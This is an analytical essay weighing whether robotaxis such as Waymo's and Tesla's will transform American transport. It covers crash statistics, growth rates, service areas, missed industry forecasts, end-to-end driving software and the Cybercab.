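Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. Human crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating those rates does not make a service "safe". Waymo points to an analysis of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, which it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars. Using recent cars accounts for the weaker safety equipment in older ones, but the human figures still include drunk drivers.

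Professional drivers would be a stricter and fairer comparison for a taxi service. In July 2026, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with a Hunter College research programme, put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. In Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, the programme's founder, Sam Schwartz, said that those drivers "may in fact be safer per mile".

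The numbers cannot support that conclusion. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, traces one-third of the statistical case to a single crash in San Francisco. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in one of them, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. If that means the case rests on three crashes, chance alone could put the 1.5 figure anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Gothamist also quotes the researchers on "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for serious crashes. City Journal found Waymo and New York's drivers "essentially tied" on deaths, but those data are also sparse. It is therefore still unclear whether Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver.

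The estimated safety benefit is also small compared with the national toll. Waymo estimated that, at 4 million miles a week, it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or about 46 a year, while road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year. Streetsblog NYC (2026) asked Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, whether the company had brought any city closer to eliminating road deaths, and he answered that it could help by getting people out of "their personal vehicles".

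The safety gain for someone who switches from driving to robotaxis is smaller than the headline figure, because the robotaxi also drives to the pickup. Nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter, so each mile of riding takes about 1.9 miles of driving. An 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile driven therefore becomes about 65% per mile ridden. That is still a large improvement on driving oneself, but not on taking a train.

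### A small map can reach much of the ride-hailing market

Waymo covers very little of the country, but supporters can reply that ride-hailing trips are concentrated in a few places. Bruce Schaller, a transport consultant, estimated in *The New Automobility* (2018) that nine large metropolitan areas accounted for 70% of Uber and Lyft trips in the United States. Uber's 2019 prospectus reported that five metropolitan areas brought in 24% of its ride bookings worldwide, and that trips to or from airports brought in 15%. These figures predate the pandemic, and ride-hailing may have spread out since.

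Suppose an operator served parts of all nine areas that contained 70% of their trip ends, and that 80% of the trips starting there also ended there. It could serve 56% of rides in those areas and, on Schaller's figure, 39% of the national market. (The 70% of trip ends and the 80% are invented for illustration.)

This argument fits Waymo poorly because the company carries riders in only three of Schaller's nine cities, the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Miami, and not in New York, Chicago, Boston, Washington, Philadelphia or Seattle. New York City alone had about 20 million Uber and Lyft trips a month in 2024, roughly eight times Waymo's current monthly total for the whole country.

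Even if robotaxis took over all ride-hailing in the country, most travel would be unchanged, because ride-hailing accounts for only about 1.6% of Americans' trips. The concentration of ride-hailing therefore supports the claim that a limited service can transform the taxi business. To transform transport, robotaxis would have to attract people who now drive themselves.

### Tenfold growth in 22 months

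When robotaxis' share is described as small, supporters point to the growth in Waymo's weekly rides between May 2024 and March 2026 and argue that a small share soon becomes substantial if it doubles often enough.

Growth was much faster in the first half of that period. Rides rose fivefold in the 11 months to April 2025 and doubled in the next 11. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated from the earlier pace to a million rides a week by early 2026, about twice what Waymo reached. If rides had kept growing after March at the 22-month average rate, they would have reached about 940,000 a week in September, about 50% more than the higher estimate for that month.

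In absolute terms growth was steadier, with Waymo adding about 200,000 weekly rides in the first 11 months and 250,000 in the next 11. Growth has slowed since then, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July 2026. Hubbard connects this with a weak summer in California. Rides there in September were still 50% above a year earlier, which is rapid growth for a transport business but much slower than the earlier tenfold rise in 22 months.

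### Railways and airlines also have narrow domains

Trains run only on track and airliners fly only between airports, yet both changed how people travel. A geofence alone is therefore a weak reason to doubt that robotaxis could do the same. The New York subway reaches only part of one city, but it carried about 1.2 billion riders in 2024, around 40 times as many as Waymo would carry in a year at its current weekly rate.

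The comparison with railways answers an objection but provides little evidence. Railways mattered because they were much better than the alternatives where they ran. A journey from New York to Chicago took about three weeks in 1830 and two days by train in 1857. A robotaxi makes the same trip as a taxi, on the same streets, at about the same speed. Any comparable gain would have to come from lower fares, fewer crashes or access for people who cannot drive.

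Robotaxis have one advantage over early railways in that their roads already exist. But a train passenger in 1857 had no private vehicle that could make the whole journey faster, whereas most Americans who might take a robotaxi own a car that can travel beyond the service area.

### If Waymo never opens another city

The four arguments fare differently if Waymo stays in its present 15 cities. The replication argument's prediction would be wrong, even though the software had worked in every city, because another problem, perhaps legal or financial, had also proved hard to solve.

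The concentration argument would hold up best. The metropolitan areas around those cities have about 76 million residents, or 22% of the US population. If these residents hail cars at the national average rate, they take 12 to 14 million ride-hailing trips a week, and Waymo provides 4% to 5% of them. Waymo could in principle grow twentyfold without entering a new city, so the growth argument could also hold for a few more years if the company kept adding cars and widening its service areas.

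The railway comparison would also hold if robotaxis stopped spreading to new areas, because it doesn't depend on them going everywhere. It would still require a gain in price, safety or access large enough to change what people do. The best evidence of such a gain so far is the safety record per mile, which would remain if expansion stopped. But if the fleet also stayed at about 4,000 cars, Waymo would have replaced the drivers on about 1% of American ride-hailing trips and changed little else about how the country travels.

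## The case that the change is gradual and local

People who see the change as gradual and local begin their argument with that 1%. Many no longer dispute that the cars drive well. In March 2026 Streetsblog NYC, a news site critical of car dependence, conceded that driverless cars "will end up being much safer" than human-driven ones, but asked what would follow.

*War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) recounts how a Hunter College team retracted a prominent study that had rated Waymo as more dangerous than New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, after Waymo pointed out errors. The team's revised figures favour Waymo, putting its injury crashes 62% lower than those drivers' and its crashes causing serious injury or death 87% lower. Waymo has never carried passengers in New York, however, so the figures compare driving on different streets.

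The rest of the sceptical case consists of three claims that people often treat as one: robotaxis are too few to matter yet, the first cities were easy ones, and a driverless taxi is still a taxi. Different evidence would refute each. Many more cars on the road would refute the first, and reliable service through a Denver winter would weaken the second. Neither would show that car owners want to travel by taxi.

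### Zipper's case against the hype

New York City let a pilot of eight Waymo cars expire on 31 March 2026, and supporters of the technology attacked the mayor and the governor for their reluctance. David Zipper, a journalist and senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, took the opposite view in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026). He had explained his reasoning a few days earlier on a panel at Hunter College, which Streetsblog NYC printed as *'A Solution, But To What Problem?'* (2026).

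Zipper said he didn't know what problem autonomous vehicles were meant to solve. If the problem is safety, he argued, New York should be among the last places to get them. Crashes killed 205 people there in 2025, the fewest since 1910, without any driverless cars. That is about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 residents, roughly a fifth of the national rate. Rural areas have many single-car crashes and little public transport or ride-hailing, yet the companies' expansion plans do not include them, which Zipper attributes to the companies choosing places where they can make money.

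He also recalled hearing 15 years ago that Uber and Lyft would reduce car ownership and carry people to and from stations. After more than a decade of research, he considers both promises hollow.

This is a good argument about priorities. It shows that New York has less to gain per resident than most places and has other ways to cut deaths, but the city could still benefit. Zipper also doesn't think robotaxis will stay harmless and marginal. He titled a June 2026 presentation *How autonomous vehicles could upend urban life*. He doubts the promised benefits more than the possible scale, so he is only partly a gradualist.

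### Too few to matter yet

New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars made 830,984 trips a day in November 2025, according to city figures in Vital City, an urban policy journal. Waymo's entire national service provided about 83,000 rides a day in September, a tenth as many.

Robotaxis would carry only a small share of travel even under large forecasts. Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* gives a forecast of about 350,000 robotaxis in total by 2035, nearly 90 times Waymo's present fleet. If all of them were in the United States and as busy as Waymo's cars in California are now, they would provide 58 million rides a week. That is about as many as the entire US ride-hailing market provides today, and about 1.6% of all trips.

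The World Economic Forum (2025) warned that deployment forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. It expected large robotaxi services to stay in "select global cities" for the next decade, and the consultancy BCG also expects the change to be evolutionary. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a backlash, according to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). Uber still plans to spend over $10 billion on autonomous vehicles. It had them in seven cities in August and aimed to reach up to 15 by the end of the year.

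In the most detailed gradualist forecast, *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, transport researcher Todd Litman (2026) expects half of new vehicles to be autonomous by about 2045 and half of the fleet by 2060. He reasons from earlier car technologies. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to spread through the market, and airbags took 25, even with a federal mandate at the end. Cars are expensive and last a long time, so households adopt new features only as fast as they replace old vehicles.

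That model works well for self-driving cars that families buy, but poorly for taxis. Nobody has to scrap a car to take a robotaxi, and each robotaxi travels much further than a private car. Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week in June, or roughly 55,000 miles a year per car, compared with the 15,000 Litman gives for a vehicle's first year. Robotaxis' share of traffic can therefore grow much faster than their share of vehicles, although they drive many of those miles without passengers. Litman himself expects taxis to be among the first vehicles to automate. But his description of the technology seems out of date. In the April 2026 edition, he still writes that automated fleets cannot work in heavy rain, which is hard to reconcile with regular service in Miami and Houston.

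### Were the first cities easy?

*Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article in the Southern California Law Review, opens by observing that robotaxis have arrived in "several sunbelt cities". If operators picked places with sun, wide roads and willing states, their success there is weak evidence that they would succeed in Boston or London. The order of Waymo's launches is a partial test of whether operators chose cities this way.

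| First public driverless rides | Cities | Harder conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2024 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Dense streets, steep hills and fog in San Francisco |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | More rain |
| January to April 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville | Tropical downpours in Florida |
| September and October 2026 | San Diego, Tampa, Denver, Las Vegas | Regular snow in Denver |

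San Francisco is a counterexample to the part about wide roads. It has about 18,600 people per square mile, and both Waymo and its former rival Cruise went there early. In 2023, 22% of its residents commuted by public transport, compared with under 2% in Austin, according to Gelinas in *New Tech Can Change a City*. New York is denser still and depends more on transit, but San Francisco is very different from a Phoenix suburb.

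San Francisco remained difficult after the service opened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a power cut there on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. With a small fleet, the same weakness could have gone unnoticed, so adding cars in a familiar city can create problems that do not appear on ordinary days.

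The sceptics have a much better case on weather. Snow is rare in 14 of Waymo's 15 cities. Denver, the exception, gets around 50 inches in a typical year, but its first passengers boarded on 1 September, so the service has yet to complete a winter with riders. In January Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about snowy cities, and Denver opened eight months later. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker still lists winter among the unsolved problems in *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument* (2026), published two weeks after that launch. The number of hours the Denver cars spend parked this winter might settle whether the service can cope with snow.

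Expansion also depends on willing states. All 15 cities are in eight states, none of them in the Northeast or Midwest. New York's pilot had a safety specialist in each car and no reported collisions in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, but the permits still lapsed. Vital City concluded that Waymo "passed the road test but failed the politics". However, eight supervised cars provide little evidence of how a driverless fleet would cope with Manhattan.

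Waymo's later launches have so far gone no worse than its earlier ones, which suggests that it didn't simply start with the easiest places and is now running out of them. Injury-crash rates in Austin and Atlanta are similar to those in the older cities, and San Diego and Tampa went from invited riders to open service in six weeks. This is good evidence that Waymo can expand to another warm American city, but much weaker evidence that it can expand to Chicago. Vital City reports that Waymo plans to cover 100 square miles of London, which will be a more useful test once passengers there can ride without a driver.

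Zipper's point about rural areas suggests a better version of the selection argument. Operators choose places where many people want a taxi, and those places often have the hardest traffic. Small-town streets may be easier to drive, but a small town has fewer riders to pay for the cars. Walker expects small cities and rural areas to get service last, although isolated residents there could benefit most. The places still without service may therefore be less profitable rather than harder to drive in, in which case better software alone would not bring robotaxis to them.

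### A taxi without a driver is still a taxi

Even if robotaxis could handle snow and every state allowed them, they would still be taxis in a country where 92% of households have a vehicle, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. Once a household has paid for a car, insurance and parking, another trip costs little more than fuel. The article notes that even buying an old car may remain cheaper for a while than traveling the same amount by robotaxi.

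Price is central to this argument, and so far removing the driver has not made rides cheap. Walker puts Waymo's fares at about the same as Uber's and Lyft's, "if not a little more", and says nobody knows when or how fast they will fall.

A simple calculation shows how far they might have to. Ride-hailing has about 1.6% of Americans' trips. Assume a price elasticity of −1.5, which means that rides vary with the fare raised to the power −1.5. Halving fares would then multiply rides by 2.8 and lift the share to about 4.5%. To reach 10%, fares would have to drop by about 70%, from $20 to $6 for a typical ride. (The elasticity is an invented but moderate figure, and shorter waits would also attract riders.)

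Uber and Lyft are a useful but imperfect precedent. Their fares had to cover a driver, which helps the case for robotaxis, but investors subsidised those fares for years and car ownership still did not fall as the companies had promised.

The objection that cars take up too much space would still apply if rides became cheaper. Zipper, in an article quoted by MIT News, calls cars "a uniquely inefficient means of moving large numbers of people" where space is limited. Walker says the same of suburban freeways, which jam when everyone making a long trip has to use them. Robotaxis also drive around empty. They spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do, according to a study reported in a June 2026 headline in Streetsblog USA's *Robot Cars Archives*. In San Diego, where Waymo opened to everyone in October, the climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) argues for safer streets and better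 transit instead, because robotaxis leave car dependence in place (*Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*).

I think this is the hardest of the three claims to answer, because it does not depend on the technology failing. But it is a claim about most people, not everyone. For someone who cannot drive, a dependable taxi can be a large change even at today's fares. Litman sees room for shared cars among households that drive less than about 6,000 miles a year, mainly in places with good alternatives. Those households could give an operator a substantial business in central San Francisco without changing much in the suburbs of Houston.

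### What was promised, and what happened

Sceptics also point to a long record of missed forecasts. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by major executives, most of it dating from 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as met. In *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars. But why?*, Zipper recalls the promises that Ford and Lyft made in 2016. The table adds forecasts that Litman collected and one that Brooks made himself.

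| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, then leading Google's project | His son would not need a driving licence in 2019 | Wrong |
| 2016 | Ford | Self-driving taxis by 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Lyft | Self-driving taxis even earlier than Ford | Missed |
| 2017 | Several investment and technology analysts | Most vehicles driving themselves by 2030 | Robotaxis carry about one in 6,000 American trips in 2026 |
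| 2018 | Brooks | No taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo had one in San Francisco about eight years early |
| 2019 | Urmson | "Hundreds or maybe thousands" of self-driving vehicles within five years | About right; Waymo had 1,500 by May 2025 |

(Elon Musk's promises about Tesla would make the table a good deal longer.)

Litman blames the optimists' financial interests and their reasoning from phones and digital cameras, which people replace every few years. Brooks adds that people confuse research, hype and large-scale deployment, which move at very different speeds. The historian Peter Norton sees a more deliberate pattern. According to Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023), his book describes four cycles of promises about high-tech driving, each offering a perfection that never arrives. Norton explains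 well why companies keep overpromising, but the first three cycles are a poor guide to whether anything will come of the current one, because it has produced robotaxis that people pay to ride in.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, is the clearest case of a service that launched and then shut down. Brooks credits it with the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems, and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped operations that autumn and disbanded the service in December 2024.

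Waymo kept driving in the same city after Cruise was ordered off the streets. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" by that order. But because Waymo continued, Cruise's closure is weak evidence that driverless taxis cannot work, and better evidence that one crash, badly handled, can put an operator out of business. Brooks thinks the American industry depends on just Waymo and Zoox, and that if both failed, investors would abandon the idea for many years.

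### Late is not never

For city taxis, the forecasters were largely right about the direction of change, though wrong about the date. Ford set 2021 as the date for its driverless taxi service, and about three years later anyone in San Francisco could hail a driverless taxi from another company. Three years is a trivial delay in the history of transport, even if it is embarrassing for a company that planned around the earlier date.

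Brooks does not accept even this, because remote staff still help the cars. He says people believe this happens every few miles, while California's figures for summer 2026 imply that it happens about once every 200 miles. His standard is also stricter than SAE International's, which permits such help at Level 4.

The reply is much weaker for private cars. Brooks points out that in 2018 a "self-driving car" meant one that a family would own and send wherever it liked. The term now usually means a taxi in a mapped area. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counts more than 20 cities worldwide with commercial driverless taxis but says that Level 5 cars are "not currently in sight". Forecasts like Urmson's in 2015 were therefore wrong about the kind of product as well as the date.

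The record also suggests that Waymo's plans for specific cities within the next year have been more reliable than its round-number targets. It named Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened service in both. It named five more cities for 2026 and had riders in all of them by February. Its broader goal for 2026 was over 20 additional cities, and it had opened in ten by the end of October, counting Miami in January.

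Sceptics' forecasts should be scored the same way. In January 2026 Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten American cities during the year, and it reached 15. He also forecast that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, which will prove wrong only if Waymo and its rivals add about 35 cities by the end of 2027.

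## The case that only a driver that works anywhere will transform transport

Forecasts that count cities, like Brooks's, assume that robotaxis spread one city at a time. Tesla, the British company Wayve and their supporters think this is the wrong thing to count. They argue that a company that maps every city and fits every car with costly sensors limits itself to the few places that are worth the effort. A system that has learned to drive in general could be switched on across a whole country, and carmakers could sell it in ordinary private cars.

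Private cars matter most to the argument. Robotaxis have to win trips from car owners, whereas a private car that drives itself would change how those owners travel without making them give anything up. The number of driverless cars could also grow much faster. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software at the end of September 2026, according to a report for Tencent's technology desk (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). That is over 400 times as many cars as Waymo has. An update that made them all driverless would immediately end Waymo's lead in fleet size.

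Even then, 1.74 million cars would be only about 0.6% of the roughly 290 million vehicles on American roads, and some subscribers live elsewhere. Older Teslas also may not get unsupervised driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027, but skipped a question about upgrading HW3, an earlier generation of its onboard computer.

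### From camera image to steering

In the older design for self-driving software, engineers divide the job. One program finds pedestrians, another tracks cars, another reads traffic lights, and a planner chooses a path from the resulting list of objects. An "end-to-end" system replaces that chain with a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and produces driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as its main developers. In a camera-only car, the network repeats this cycle many times a second:

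1. Cameras around the car capture images.
2. The network compresses the images into a set of numbers that represent the scene, and combines them with recent images, the car's speed and the route.
3. From these numbers it computes a path for the next few seconds, or the steering and speed directly.
4. A controller turns the result into movements of the steering, motor and brakes, and the cameras capture the changed scene.

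The network learns to stop at a red light from recordings of people driving, without anyone writing a rule for it. The simplest form of training adjusts the network to make the average of (*f*(*o*) − *a*)² as small as possible, where *o* is what the cameras recorded at some moment, *a* is what the driver then did and *f*(*o*) is the network's output. Tesla moved to this approach for city streets in 2024 with version 12 of its software, which replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla's recordings come from customers' cars.

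A network trained only to copy human drivers can compound its own mistakes. If it lets the car drift slightly to the left, it has few examples to copy, because careful drivers rarely drift, and its next error may be larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that errors from pure imitation can grow with the square of a drive's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the errors. Developers respond by adding examples of recovery from mistakes and by training in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car.

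Tesla uses end-to-end learning, does without detailed maps and relies on cameras alone, but a company can make any of these choices without the others. Wayve's software can use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the car Nissan has shown with Wayve's system has both. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large learned models. The two camps have therefore moved closer together than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mainly about what a car needs besides a good neural network.

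### Wayve's drives in unfamiliar cities

A driving system "generalises" if it performs about as well on roads it wasn't trained on as on roads it was. For a system trained in London, a new London street is a mild test, another British city is harder, and a country that drives on the other side of the road is harder still. Developers call the test "zero-shot" if they give the system no local training or detailed local map beforehand.

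In an early test in 2021, Wayve took a system trained on driving in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester, with a safety operator at the wheel. But the system needed local experience when it began driving in the United States. Wayve said in 2025 that 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, had brought performance there up to the British level. It then set out to drive in 500 cities, and reported reaching 90 of them in the first 90 days, again with an operator in the car.

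The 2021 test is a sensible way to measure transfer, because the training city and the test cities are known and different. The American result may be more useful commercially. Eight weeks is a short time to collect data for a whole country, and if later countries need less, a carmaker could sell one system nearly everywhere.

But a system can generalise perfectly to new cities and still be unfit to drive alone. If it needs a person's help every 50 miles in both London and Leeds, it has generalised, but neither city can have a driverless service. The distances driven are also far too short to measure safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars covered 100 miles in each of the 90 cities, or 9,000 miles in all. On the human benchmark in Waymo's safety data, an average driver has one injury crash in about 265,000 miles, so even a mediocre driver would probably have none in 9,000. An alert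 operator makes a crash even less likely.

Tesla has far more evidence of the same kind. By the end of September, its supervised software was available in nine EU countries, where customers had driven over 100 million miles with it, as 苏 reports. This shows that one system can cope with the roads of many countries when a person is watching. Tesla's robotaxis are the best place to look for evidence of whether it can cope without one.

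### What Musk promised and what Tesla delivered

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has forecast driverless Teslas for years. *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* (Stumpf, 2025) and Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* record most of the promises below.

| Made in | Promise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road by 2020 | None |
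| January 2025 | Teslas "with no one in them" in Austin by June 2025 | Service began in June with safety monitors; driverless public rides followed in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a person in nearly every car |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the end of 2025 | Missed; now promised for 2027 |
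| October 2025 | At least 500 cars in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of 2025 | About 42 and 130 |
| Early 2026 | Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of 2026 | Only Dallas and Houston by 9 June; the Florida cities by August; Phoenix and Las Vegas still missing in November |
| January 2026 | "Widespread" across the US by the end of 2026 | Eight cities in two states by 19 November |

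The eight cities are Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Bay Area passengers use the same app, but a driver supervises every car. Tesla's regulatory counsel told California officials in a November 2025 email that the software there is "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Bloomberg obtained the email, and Insurance Journal carried Bloomberg's report as *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

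Tesla's fleet was tiny until the summer of 2026 and then grew quickly. No single count covers the year, so the table combines counts of different things.

| Date (2026) | Cars | What the figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 4 to 8 | Cars seen running without a monitor in Austin |
| 9 June | 59 | Whole Texas fleet, from state records |
| August | 196 | Cars tracked in Texas and Florida |
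| Early September | 420 | Cars registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs |
| 2 December | Over 1,300 | All cars tracked, probably including the supervised ones in the Bay Area |

The August row is the sum of the city figures that EVwire took from Robotaxi Tracker, which also listed about 657 supervised cars in the Bay Area. If that number has not changed much, the December total includes roughly 650 cars that can run without a driver. The September figure comes from TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The number of registered cars is only an upper limit on how many operate without a monitor. Around June, when Tesla had permission for 42 cars in Texas, Electrek counted just 14 operating that way.

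Distance is a better measure of use. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a person on board by 22 July, a million by early September and about 2 million by the end of that month. In its best week up to late October, it covered 558,000 miles. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, about seven times Tesla's best week.

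On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. A rough check suggests that it does. If the record week was in mid-October, weekly driverless miles would have had to grow by about 17% every week for the total to reach 10 million by 2 December. By the end of November they would have exceeded 1.4 million a week, or over 2,000 per car for 650 cars, twice what Waymo's cars drive. Either the total includes both kinds of driving or the tracker misses a large part of Tesla's fleet.

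### Waits, detours and a disputed map

Tesla's early riders often had trouble getting a car. A Bloomberg reporter who tried the service in Austin in the spring of 2026 waited up to 30 minutes for a ride, and at times the app accepted no bookings. Three of the reporter's ten rides had a safety monitor in the front seat. One driverless car arrived, displayed an error message and would not start, and another stopped in an alley and blocked a truck. The whole fleet had a few dozen cars at the time, so the waits at least may have shortened since.

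*Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a trip that more cars would not have shortened. In September, Tesla's robotaxis did not use highways, and riders believed that they also avoided level railway crossings. The car therefore followed a commuter line far south to a bridge, crossed it, and drove back up the other side. The fare was $20, about the market rate, but the app had not shown an estimate of the trip time.

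Tesla's published maps can also overstate where people can ride. On 26 October the company stretched its Houston area into the shape of a rocket, reaching from the north-western suburbs to downtown. Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla that summer, tested it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, describes his video, in which the app refuses a pickup point well inside the published boundary and quotes about 40 minutes for a two-block trip. McKanna says other operators' maps are often "kind of fake" too, but called Houston's the worst he had seen. Tesla's 250 square miles there therefore can't be compared with a service area where most addresses work.

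### The Cybercab

The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, is the clearest example of the drive-anywhere idea. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, had reached Dallas by 19 November, and is due in Miami on 10 December. Tesla's Texas factory can build over 125,000 a year, and Musk eventually wants two million on American roads.

In November Tesla began offering the Cybercab to selected private customers. The car is priced at $29,990 and requires a $1,000 non-refundable deposit and a subscription of $299 a month, with the first month included. Tesla is aiming for December deliveries in Austin (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). The car does not run without the subscription, so five years of ownership would cost about $47,600 before electricity, insurance and repairs.

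Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, doubted in October that a buyer could use a Cybercab at all. The car's legal status is unsettled because the federal regulator has questioned how Tesla certified a car without controls. Even with approval, a Cybercab's owner couldn't take the wheel where the software stops working, as the owner of an ordinary Tesla can. If Tesla's geofence applies to private Cybercabs, it will restrict an owner more than it restricts a robotaxi passenger, who can make the next trip in something else.

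### Waymo's "false summit"

In late August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the most direct reply so far to the argument that driver assistance can become full autonomy simply by being improved. The post calls that approach a "false summit", the lower peak that a climber mistakes for the top. It does not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads several of the lessons as aimed at the company.

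The argument about supervision is that a person behind the wheel hides the software's worst mistakes. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles the software makes an error that would injure someone, and that drivers catch 98% of these errors (both figures are made up). Supervised cars would then have one injury crash per 500,000 miles, which is better than the human average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a year and might well conclude that the car hardly needs supervision. Without drivers, the same software would have an injury crash every 10,000 miles, 26 times the human rate. Developers can study each intervention and simulate what would have happened next, but Waymo argues that only driving with nobody on board exposes the situations that people "unconsciously smooth over".

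Waymo also defends its sensors, maps and safety checks. Radar works in rain and fog that obscure a camera's view, and lidar measures shapes precisely. The map helps where visibility is poor and speeds up validation before the first driverless trip. A separate system checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale. This claim comes from the company with the most experience, which would also gain the most if regulators adopted its methods as the standard.

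Musk has long dismissed lidar as "a fool's errand", and Waymo's co-chief executive had wished rivals luck without it earlier in August, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Musk came closest to replying to the "false summit" post in October. Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, against a Waymo average of 406,000, and he wrote that it "was never a real contest". But he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June.

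The Austin figure is still better evidence than the boast. Tesla began with driver assistance, declared its Model Y robotaxis to be Level 4 in Texas, and by October was driving about as far without a person in Austin as Waymo had a few months earlier. This shows that a company can start with driver assistance and get to a driverless service. Waymo's post claims only that this path can't get there *safely*, and Tesla's crash record is too limited to test that.

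Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports that in July Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, cited "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 driverless miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and have a 29% chance of having none. The 2 million miles driven by the end of September are more informative, since human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance. But a fair comparison would need the adjustments for place and reporting that Waymo and the insurance institute make, and nobody has yet published one for Tesla.

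### Tesla's own geofences

A system that can drive anywhere should not need a boundary, but each of Tesla's driverless services has one, which the company widens in stages, much as Waymo does. In Austin, Tesla at first allowed driverless cars in only part of the area where monitored cars ran. The driverless cars reached the rest of that area around the beginning of June, and by early December the service extended to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

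Some of these boundaries have causes other than the software. Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation, and a company with few cars has good reason to keep them close together. Neither reason explains why the cars stayed off Austin's highways in September, since Texas permits robotaxis there and using the highways would have made the fleet more productive. Musk said in April that the cars were sometimes "scared to cross railroads", got stuck at broken traffic lights, or drove in circles around roadworks. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that by October Tesla's expansion plans included screening for dangerous railway crossings. A system that could drive anywhere was supposed to make such local checks unnecessary.

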